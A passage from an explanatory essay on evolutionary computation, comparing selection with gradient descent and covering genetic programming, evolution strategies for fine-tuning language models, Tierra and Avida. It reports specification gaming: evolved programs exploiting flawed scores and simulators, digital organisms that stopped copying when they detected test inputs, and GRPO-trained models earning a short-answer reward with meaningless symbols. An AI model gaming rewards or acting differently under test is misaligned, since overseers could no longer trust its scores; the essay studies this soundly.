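Langdon attributes the slowdown to the fact that most changes to a large program never affect its output. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) tested this with programs evolved to produce the first 20 numbers of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. Langdon ran ten populations of 50,000 programs for 1,000 generations and took one program from each population. At every position in these programs, he replaced the calculated value with a random number and checked whether the final output changed. He made 9,743,720 of these replacements across all 20 test cases, and the output stayed the same in 99.7% of them.

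This happens because calculations lose information. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, and later steps in the program can't recover which numbers were added. Multiplying by zero discards the other number. A change deep in a tree has to survive many such steps to reach the root. In the Fibonacci programs, the share of disruptions that survived fell by a factor of 100 over every 14 to 23 levels.

Selection acts only on differences in score, so it can neither favour nor remove a change whose effect is lost before it reaches the root of the program tree. The deep parts of a large program therefore form a flat region of the fitness landscape, where changes don't affect the score. Making the program larger mostly adds more of these deep parts, which gives crossover more places to make changes that have no effect.

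Evolved programs contain a lot of useless code, which could make them unusually insensitive to changes. But Langdon's *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* found the same insensitivity in randomly generated formulas with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications. Even with 1,501 test cases, deep mutations rarely affected fitness.

The slowdown may be fixable. Langdon (2023) found that trees of between 10 and 100 levels were best able to keep improving. Langdon (2024) proposed building systems from many small trees, each in close contact with its environment, so that a change has only a short distance to travel before it affects the score. If this works, the slowdown is a fault of the encoding and not a general limit on selection. But an engineer would have to recognise and fix the fault, because running the same system on a faster computer would mostly produce larger programs.

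### Flaws in the score or the simulator

A change that affects the score can still be useless if the score doesn't measure what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues chose the 32 most striking accounts of surprising results from 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how often such surprises occur. But they think the most common kind is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what their fitness function rewarded.

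Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. When researchers used GenProg to repair a sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers to be out of order.

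Simulators have similar weaknesses. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control program that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The programs applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store. It rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. In another project, William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

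Engineers can often use a simulator that is accurate only under the conditions they expect. An evolutionary algorithm needs one that is accurate under any conditions its candidates can create, because candidates that raise their score by triggering an error have more offspring. Testing more candidates raises the chance that one will trigger such an error.

This makes it risky to save computation by simulating the environment coarsely. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Selection favoured robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, which moved the robots. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the robots' minimum size, and adjusted the time steps. Halving a time step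 roughly doubles the computation for each simulated second.

The commenters who thought simulating an environment would add little to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP assumed that a limited amount of detail would be enough. That may be true for the animals' ordinary behaviour, but these cases suggest that selection would also favour behaviour that exploits the missing detail. No one can say how much computation it would take to prevent this, because that depends on which errors in the simulation affect the score.

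Some corrections need hardly any computation. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so the evolved networks simply switched between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem.

Other corrections take several attempts. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because some organisms escaped removal by not copying themselves when they received the test's fixed inputs. Ofria then made the inputs random, but organisms that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying could still pass the test. He succeeded when he tracked copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment. A researcher would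 have to repeat part or all of a run after each correction, which is practical for small experiments but not for anything close to 10^41 FLOP.

Even a design that works in a good simulator may be useless outside it. At the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, Josh Bongard discussed his work on evolving designs for small robots made of living animal cells. Many of the early designs were impossible to build.

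### How the algorithms differ from biology

Miikkulainen and Forrest compared evolutionary algorithms with biological evolution and found three main differences. The algorithms use small populations and strong selection, mostly encode solutions directly, and have not produced any major transitions. In a major transition, units that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger whole, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms.

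Researchers use strong selection because it is efficient, but it quickly removes neutral and slightly harmful mutations, and the population tends to settle on a local peak. Natural populations are often larger and under weaker selection, so they can keep such mutations long enough for some to lead to major improvements. The Royal Road results fit this account, since rapid copying caused the hitchhiking, and the best hill climber succeeded because it accepted neutral changes. But neutral changes help only if they lead to genomes where further changes affect fitness. In Langdon's deep trees, nearly every change is neutral, which slows progress.

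Larger populations can reduce the computation needed to find a solution. In Langdon's Fibonacci experiments, 1.3% of runs with populations of 2,000 programs found a solution within 50 generations, compared with about 47% of runs with populations of 50,000. The small populations therefore needed roughly 7.7 million evaluations per solution, and the large ones 5.3 million. Making the population 25 times as large cut the computation per solution by only about a third.

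In a direct encoding, each part of the genome specifies a part of the solution, such as the strength of one connection in a neural network. An animal's genes encode it indirectly, by guiding a process of growth in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Miikkulainen and Forrest argue that direct encodings can't produce anything as complex as an organism. They acknowledge that the indirect encodings researchers have tried often perform no better, and suspect this is because those encodings leave out most of biological development.

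The lack of major transitions is probably the most serious difference for anyone hoping to evolve intelligence from simple beginnings. In some systems, simulated creatures first evolve to run, turn and hit, then to combine these abilities into pursuit and attack, and finally to combine those into fight-or-flight behaviour. But people designed each move to a new level of organisation, and selection only filled in the details.

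Miikkulainen and Forrest nevertheless expect more computing power, richer encodings and richer environments to make evolution in computers more open-ended and allow more complex interactions between evolving populations. They think imitating biology more closely could help with weak selection and indirect encodings. Reproducing major transitions may take longer, because biologists can describe them but can't yet explain how they happened.

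They also point out that computing power had grown by a factor of millions in two decades. This had not led to a major transition by 2021, which is some evidence that hardware is not the main obstacle. The evidence is weak because few researchers had used the extra power to run large populations under weak selection for a long time.

Imitating biology in this way would also require much more computation. At Kimura's maximum rate, a variant carried by one individual in 1,000 takes over in about ten generations. If the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by only 1% per generation, the variant needs about 700 generations just to reach half the population, and a larger population requires more evaluations per generation. Some researchers have moved away from biology instead. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), for example, describes using a language model as the variation operator in genetic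 programming.

One participant at the Santa Fe workshop worried that better designs might not help much if the main limitation is that evolutionary algorithms can't run for billions of years, as microbial evolution did before animals appeared. The computer scientist Dave Ackley agreed in general, but thought researchers could still make progress on more modest applications if they were clear about which shortcuts they had taken and how these affected larger systems.

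## Evolution compared with gradient descent on neural networks

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units influence one another. Developers normally set them by gradient descent, but an evolutionary algorithm can also set them for the same task. Researchers can therefore measure how much computation each method needs, which matters when comparing evolution's total computation with that of AI training.

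### Estimating a gradient from random changes

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the score would change if that weight increased. To calculate it, a computer runs the network on some data (the forward pass), then works back through the layers to get all these rates at once (the backward pass). Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that leaving out the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation. A complete gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights there are.

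Evolution strategies use only forward passes. Each generation, the program makes *n* copies of one parent network, adds random numbers to all their weights, and scores them. It then moves the parent by an average of the random changes, weighted by the scores:

new weights = old weights + *α* × (*F*₁*ε*₁ + *F*₂*ε*₂ + … + *F*ₙ*ε*ₙ) / (*nσ*)

Here *ε*₁ is the list of random numbers for the first copy, *σ* sets the size of the changes, *F*₁ is the first copy's score, and *α* sets the size of the step. Salimans and colleagues test every random change along with its negative, −*ε*, which reduces the noise.

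Suppose a network has four weights and scores 100. Each unit added to the first weight is worth 4 points, each unit added to the second is worth 2, and the others have no effect, so the gradient is (4, 2, 0, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, let every random number be 1 or −1, and let *σ* be 0.1. Two mirrored pairs might give:

| Random numbers (*ε*) | Score (*F*) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 100.6 |
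| (−1, −1, 1, −1) | 99.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 100.2 |
| (−1, 1, −1, −1) | 99.8 |

Multiplying each list by its score and adding them up gives (1.6, 0.8, −0.8, 1.6). Dividing by *nσ*, which is 0.4, gives an estimated gradient of (4, 2, −2, 4). The first two entries are correct, but the last two should be zero. Each score combines the effects of all four weights, so changes to the useless weights appear helpful if they happened to coincide with a good score. The hitchhiking zeros in the Royal Road experiments are a similar effect.

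The problem grows with the number of weights. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that with *d* weights and *n* mirrored pairs of this kind, the squared error is on average (*d* − 1)/*n* times the squared length of the true gradient. This ratio is 1.5 in the example and about 10,000 with a million weights and 100 pairs, which makes the error about 100 times as long as the gradient. To keep the error constant, the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. Each evaluation also takes more computation in a larger network, so the computation per step grows with the square of the number of weights.

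However, the difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score, so a raw count of weights can overstate it. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple model that receives every input twice and so has twice as many weights. The problem is no harder, and evolution strategies solve it equally well if the programmer adjusts the size of the changes and steps.

### Robots, Atari games and handwritten digits

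Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, to control simulated robots. Evolution strategies needed seven to eight times as much simulated experience as an established reinforcement learning method on the hopping and walking tasks, but about a third as much on a swimming task.

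They also trained larger networks to play 51 Atari video games. Evolution strategies scored higher than a reinforcement learning method called A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. Evolution strategies used a billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, but about the same amount of computation, because they needed no backward passes and no separate estimate of future rewards.

Evolution strategies are easy to spread across many machines, which only have to exchange scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The faster run used more computation, though, at about 240 core-hours compared with about 200.

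Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a genetic algorithm that copied the best networks with random mutations, without averaging them. It evolved networks with over four million weights and was competitive on Atari games. Training took about four hours per game on one desktop computer, or one hour on 720 cores. The algorithm used a billion frames, five times as many as DQN, an earlier reinforcement learning method. On a few games, the best of many random networks beat established methods, which suggests that those games were not demanding. The genetic algorithm took much longer than evolution strategies to learn humanoid walking.

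Reinforcement learning is at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it can backpropagate through the network but not through the game, so it also has to estimate its gradient from noisy trials. Salimans and colleagues explain that this noise grows with the number of actions in a trial, while the noise in evolution strategies doesn't.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared the two methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for which a computer can calculate the exact gradient on each batch of images. Their network had 3.27 million weights. Evolution strategies estimated the gradient from 10,000 altered copies of the network per step, and the estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the exact gradient. After 2,000 steps, evolution strategies nevertheless recognised 96.99%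 of digits, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent.

Researchers added noise to gradient descent until it behaved like evolution strategies, to find out what evolution strategies would need to match ordinary gradient descent. When the noisy gradient had a 20% correlation with the original, accuracy reached 98.99% after 40,000 steps, close to the 99.11% of ordinary gradient descent. Evolution strategies needed about 274,000 copies of the network per step to reach that correlation, or about 91,000 times the computation of a forward and backward pass.

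These correlations agree with the error formula, which implies a correlation of about √(*n*/(*n* + *d*)). If the copies came in mirrored pairs, 5,000 pairs should give 3.9% and 137,000 pairs should give 20%. Such low correlations can be enough partly because gradient descent is noisy too. It uses a small batch of images at each step, and the true gradients for two random batches had an average correlation of 39%. Zhang and colleagues still considered the extra computation "clearly unwarranted" when the exact gradient is available.

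### Evolving architectures and learning rules

Gradient descent adjusts weights, but it offers no direct way to decide whether a network needs another layer. Evolution may be better suited to that kind of choice. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, started with very simple networks and let mutations change their structure, while gradient descent trained each candidate's weights. The best network got 94.6% of images right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, but the best human-designed networks still did better.

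In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), Real and colleagues evolved a network, AmoebaNet-A, that beat human designs. It reached 83.9% accuracy, then a record, on ImageNet, a much harder set of images with a thousand categories. But they used an existing search space in which people had already fixed most of the architecture. Each network was a stack of repeated modules, and evolution chose only the operations and connections inside two types of module. A search trained about 20,000 candidates on 450 graphics processors in a week. In the same search space, evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, and random search finished behind both.

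Random search was more competitive than this suggests. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that it could compete with leading search methods in hand-built spaces of this kind. Selection can add little when people have already made most candidates reasonably good.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) gave evolution an even better start by filling the initial population with the Transformer, the human-designed architecture on which most large language models are based. The evolved version had 37.6% fewer weights than a large Transformer and matched its translation quality. Searches that began with random architectures did worse.

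In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed far more of the human design. Each candidate was a short program of basic mathematical operations, with no ready-made layers or gradients. People still supplied the operations, the small image-recognition tasks, and the division of each program into setup, prediction and learning parts. Good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's lead over random search grew as they became rarer.

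The evolved programs included two-layer neural networks that learned by gradient descent, which is much better than selection at adjusting weights. Evolving a learning method is also closer to what happens in nature than evolving every weight, because much of the detail in an animal's brain comes from experience. The experiment shows that selection can find a simple learning rule when people provide suitable parts and tasks, though the programs were tiny compared with modern AI systems.

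### Fine-tuning large language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model by gradient descent on an enormous amount of text, and then fine-tune it for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of such models with evolution strategies. They used 30 altered copies per step for models with up to eight billion weights, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million.

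The main test compared evolution strategies with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on a task called Countdown. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. All the methods used the same number of training examples.

| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
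| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth of the examples. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes earned the reward with meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this, even without the penalty.

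The advantage on Countdown does not carry over to every task. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary evolution strategies averaged 72.07%, GRPO 73.26%, and an improved version of evolution strategies 73.53%. These differences are small enough that speed and memory may matter more when choosing a method.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes each evaluation much more efficient. A network stores most of its weights in large tables. EGGROLL can draw one random number for each row and each column, then multiply the two for each entry, instead of drawing a separate number for every entry. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes about 8,000 random numbers instead of 17 million. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for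 billion-weight models with large populations.

This shortcut adds very little noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that it increases the sampling variance by 0.098% for a table of that width. In a Countdown test using a model of 1.5 billion weights, with equal time and hardware, Sarkar and colleagues' method reached 35% accuracy, while GRPO reached 23%.

### Why a few perturbations can be enough

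With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the formula implies an extremely noisy estimate. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in a useful one. They also found that for much of a run, all 30 altered copies could be worse than the parent, even though the parent kept improving.

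This is because the step is much smaller than the changes used to find it. Each copy moves a long way in a random direction, which damages the model. But the copies' relative scores contain information about which directions are better, and averaging cancels much of the random movement. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the combined step is about a tenth as long as the change to each copy. In their model of the fitness landscape, the damage from random movement grows with the square of its length, so the step does less than a hundredth of the damage done by the change to each copy.

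Averaging the copies reduces the noise but keeps the direction of improvement, so adding copies helps only until the remaining noise does little damage. In the Sudoku experiment, that took about 30 copies. Averaging also worked better than picking the best of the 30 copies and taking a small step in its direction.

This works only if most random directions have little effect on the score. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that changing a pretrained model's weights together along a small number of directions can fine-tune it as effectively as adjusting every weight. The problem is therefore much smaller than the count of seven billion weights implies.

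The number of copies needed also depends on the reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two kinds of earlier experiments. Those that scored the probability a model gave to the correct answer needed only one mirrored pair, while those that scored answers only as right or wrong needed about 30 copies. As in the needle-in-a-haystack problem, selection takes more trials when the reward gives no partial credit.

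Pretraining may make improvements so easy to find that the search hardly needs evolution. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 best, and had them vote on each answer. This was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies given the same training computation, although running 50 models takes much more computation per answer. Random changes were more likely to improve larger pretrained models.

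Some of these gains may have little to do with new abilities. Gan and Isola acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from better-formatted answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes substantial gains from a similar procedure that leaves every weight unchanged and adds a fixed random bias to the model's output. This shows that better scores are not enough to establish that there are useful alternatives among nearby weights, though it does not rule them out.

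Researchers also disagree about how well evolution strategies work on large models. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct method "ineffective and unstable" at this scale and recommends searching a much smaller space built from directions that reduce error. The title of *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on one task may also damage abilities the model already had.

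### Training a network from nothing

A successful fine-tuning run starts from weights that already contain most of what the model needs. Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained the Qwen 2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, pretraining the model with seven billion weights took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned this model for 500 steps, and in each step 30 copies of it each answered 800 problems. If an answer takes about 300 tokens, the run used about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what gradient descent had used in pretraining.

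An untrained network is a much worse starting point for selection. Gan and Isola compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack, because extremely few nearby networks are better at the tasks people care about. They also experimented with a small network that continues simple curves, such as straight lines and waves. When the network had been pretrained on several kinds of curve, random changes to it produced many plausible continuations, including good ones. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on its predictions, and good solutions were far away.

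Evolution strategies can still train small language models from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a six-layer model to predict text one character at a time, using populations of up to 1,048,576. It needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text (lower is better), while a Transformer trained by gradient descent on the same number of sequences per step needed 3.58. The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones, although similarly small populations had worked for fine-tuning.

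This comparison does not isolate the training method, because the two networks had different architectures. The Transformer was also trained with a basic form of gradient descent instead of AdamW, the usual choice for language models. Both models were weak. For comparison, Claude Shannon estimated English at roughly 3.3 to 3.6 bits per letter for a predictor that knows only the previous letter.

More random changes per step do not necessarily help when the total computation is fixed. Chaubard and colleagues trained a network of 8.44 million weights for about 150 GPU-hours, mostly without backward passes. It reached 2.9 bits per byte with either 64 or 1,024 random changes per step, because the larger number gave better estimates but left time for fewer steps. Splitting the network into two separately trained parts improved the result to 2.5 bits per byte, because fewer weights had to share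 each score. However, the two parts could no longer learn together, and a short initial stage had used an exact gradient for the output layer. These results are not directly comparable with those of Sarkar and colleagues, which come from different text.

In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026), pretraining with forward passes alone stopped improving early, while AdamW converged on the same budget. *EA4LLM* (2025), by contrast, reports that error fell steadily in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with a population of 30. But falling error does not by itself show that a method can produce a capable model, or do so with a practical amount of computation.

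### How much a FLOP of selection is worth

The experiments give very different exchange rates between selection and gradient-based training.

| Task | Computation used by evolution strategies relative to gradient-based training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | About the same | Higher scores on 23 games, lower on 28 |
| Recognising digits | About 91,000 times as much per step | Projected to be nearly equal |
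| Small language model from scratch | About 180 times as much, in GPU-hours | Slightly better, with a different architecture |
| Countdown, with a pretrained model | Usually under a fifth of the examples, with no backward passes | Equal accuracy |

Evolution strategies do well when the exact gradient is unavailable or when pretraining has left few important directions to search, but they do badly when a backward pass can give an exact gradient for millions of weights. If training a network of seven billion weights required gradient estimates with a 20% correlation to the true gradient, each step would take about 580 million evaluations, or 190 million times the computation of a gradient descent step. This figure may be far too pessimistic, since fine-tuning works with much lower correlations, but no experiment has shown that such low correlations are enough to pretrain a capable model.

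An exchange rate of 180 would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP of selection to about 6 × 10^38 FLOP of gradient descent. A rate of 91,000 would reduce it to about 10^36, and a rate of 190 million to about 5 × 10^32. None of these figures is an estimate of the compute that intelligence requires, because natural selection did not set every synapse separately. Cotra's total also includes animals' learning during their lives, which may be much more efficient than selection.

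The exchange rate has the opposite effect on compute estimates for evolving an AI from scratch. Training GPT-4 by gradient descent took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and evolving a similar network's weights could take many orders of magnitude more. Someone who treats the two kinds of FLOP as equal may overestimate the compute engineers need if they start from nature's total, and underestimate the compute artificial evolution needs if they start from the amount used to train today's AI.

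## Self-copying programs that evolve in software

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote a fitness function, and a separate procedure copied the candidates that scored well. In nature, organisms copy themselves and nobody scores them. Digital organisms are programs that also copy themselves, so their evolution is the closest software equivalent of the process that produced intelligence. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually build them to study evolution, not to solve engineering problems.

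A digital organism's genome is a list of instructions that a simulated processor carries out one after another. Some of the instructions form a loop that copies the whole list into free memory. When the copy is complete, it gets its own processor and starts copying itself too. Occasional copying errors create variation. Once memory is full, each new organism replaces an old one. Processor time is also limited, so an organism leaves more offspring if it can copy itself with fewer instructions or gets more processor time.

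### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built an early system of this kind, called Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). He used a simulated computer partly because evolving programs on a real one might turn into viruses that are hard to remove. Almost any mutation in ordinary machine code stops a program from working, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which programs find places in their code by searching for short patterns instead of using exact addresses.

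He wrote one 80-instruction ancestor by hand and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. It could only copy itself. Its descendants soon filled most of the memory, with about 375 organisms at a time.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In the ancestor, one pattern marks the start of the copying routine and another marks the end of the genome. Changing a single bit turns the first pattern into the second. An organism with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine. They can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets organisms run, though not overwrite, code in one another's memory, so the short offspring find and use a neighbour's copying routine.

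Some 79-instruction organisms then proved resistant to these parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite got round the resistance. Other organisms took over the processor of any parasite that used their copying routine and made it copy their own genome instead, which drove the parasites extinct. Later organisms could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, and 27-instruction programs then began to exploit that arrangement. All this took about a billion instructions, or 17 hours at the speed of the larger computers Ray used.

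In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray also describes a run of 15 billion instructions. It produced an organism that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether the copy was finished. Programmers also use this technique, called loop unrolling.

Ray designed the ancestor and the language, and he set the mutation rates, the rule for sharing processor time, and a procedure that removed organisms when memory was 80% full, starting with the oldest and most error-prone. He also let organisms run one another's code, without which the 45-instruction parasites would have left no offspring. But he did not reward parasitism or resistance, which arose from competition between the organisms. Most of the adaptations he reports are better ways of getting copied, since there was little else in Tierra to adapt to.

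### Evolving a logic function in Avida

Tierra inspired the physicist Chris Adami to develop Avida, which he wanted to be as useful for experiments as Lenski's bacteria (O'Neill 2003, *Digital Evolution*). Avida's main addition was to give organisms extra processor time for doing calculations. Researchers choose which calculations to reward, so Avida is partway between Tierra and an evolutionary algorithm with a set goal.

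In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria, Adami and a colleague used Avida to investigate how complex abilities evolve. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms on a grid. Their programs could contain 26 different instructions. The ancestor's program was 50 instructions long, with 15 for copying itself and 35 that did nothing. Each offspring replaced whatever was in its parent's cell or a neighbouring cell. Each instruction copied had a 0.25% chance of error, and copying occasionally inserted or deleted instructions, so the ancestor's offspring had 0.225 mutations on average. A run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of copying.

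The organisms could get extra processor time by performing nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, given 1100 and 1010, EQU outputs 1001.

The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NAND operations. In the example, NAND of the two inputs gives 0111. NAND of that result with each input gives 1011 and 1101, and NAND of those two gives 0110. NAND of 0110 with itself gives 1001. An organism also has to read the inputs, store the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

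Performing one of the two simplest functions doubled an organism's processor time. The reward doubled for each further NAND a function needed, reaching a factor of 32 for EQU. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions ran about 34 million times as fast as one that performed none. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function.

Lenski and colleagues then changed which of the simpler functions earned a reward.

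| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU never evolved when none of them was rewarded, even though the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genomes. They tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster. Together they tested about 10^9 genomes, while there are about 10^27 possible sequences of 19 instructions. Many different sequences perform EQU, so the search was easier than finding one specific sequence among 10^27, but it was still too hard without rewards for simpler functions.

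Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer for biology, where the question is whether selection can build something complex out of useful parts. It is less help for evolving intelligence, because Lenski's team could set the rewards by counting how many NANDs each function needed, and nobody has a similar list of steps towards a mind.

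Discover (2005) reports that Charles Ofria, one of the four researchers, later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms worked on, so that a calculation earned less when many organisms performed it. Every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that evolution had more opportunities because several specialised types of organism now lived side by side. Parasites may have a similar effect. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) says that adding them to Avida increased the diversity of their hosts and the complexity the hosts eventually reached.

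### Harmful mutations that became necessary

Avida records every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the ancestry of the organisms that performed EQU. In the population they studied most closely, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first such organism, each step being a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 left it unchanged.

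Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same line. But the one at step 110 disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genome. The next mutation in one of their lines produced EQU but disabled another simple function, AND. Based on the rewards for these three functions, the new organism ran eight times as fast as its parent and four times as fast as its grandparent.

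To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU, the researchers reversed it in the organism that performed the function. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that genome. They repeated the test in the other populations. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

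An algorithm that discards every candidate worse than its parent would have missed these three routes. But most populations reached EQU without a harmful mutation immediately before it, so tolerating such mutations is not generally required, though it adds possible routes.

In the population the researchers studied most closely, a single mutation completed EQU, but the function depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Removing any one of the 35 destroyed EQU, and 22 of them were also needed for simpler, earlier functions.

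### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program, and separated the halves. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and there was no fitness function.

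The main experiments used BFF, a language with ten instructions adapted from Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, a self-copying program took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, which is up to a billion interactions if every program took part once per epoch. In one run that the researchers traced in detail, the first self-copier that went on to spread appeared after about 2,350 epochs, or about 150 million interactions.

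Self-copiers took over in about half the runs even without random mutations and with a fixed schedule of pairings. Self-copiers already in the initial random code could not explain the result, because only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, came to a different conclusion in *BFF*. They developed a test that could recognise a self-copier before it spread. In a slightly different version of the language, the first self-copier appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction changes up to two programs, so this amounts to testing up to 5 million programs. They compared this with generating programs at random, without any interaction.

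| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random, with half the bytes chosen from the instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, so a copy lands in the right place. Interaction reduced the number of programs needed to find a self-copier by a factor of six, while a better choice of random bytes reduced it by a factor of 300. Self-copiers still needed interaction to spread through the soup, but Knierim and colleagues no longer think interaction is an unusually powerful way of finding them.

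The choice of language matters even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried versions of Forth (an older programming language), the instruction sets of two real processors, and SUBLEQ (a language with only one instruction).

| Language | Length of a self-copier | Did self-copiers arise? |
|---|---|---|
| Forth variant | 1 byte for the simplest | In almost all runs, within 1,000 epochs |
| Intel 8080 processor | 2 bytes, repeated | Yes |
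| Zilog Z80 processor | Up to 16 bytes | Yes, in several successive types |
| SUBLEQ variant | 25 bytes, written by hand | No |
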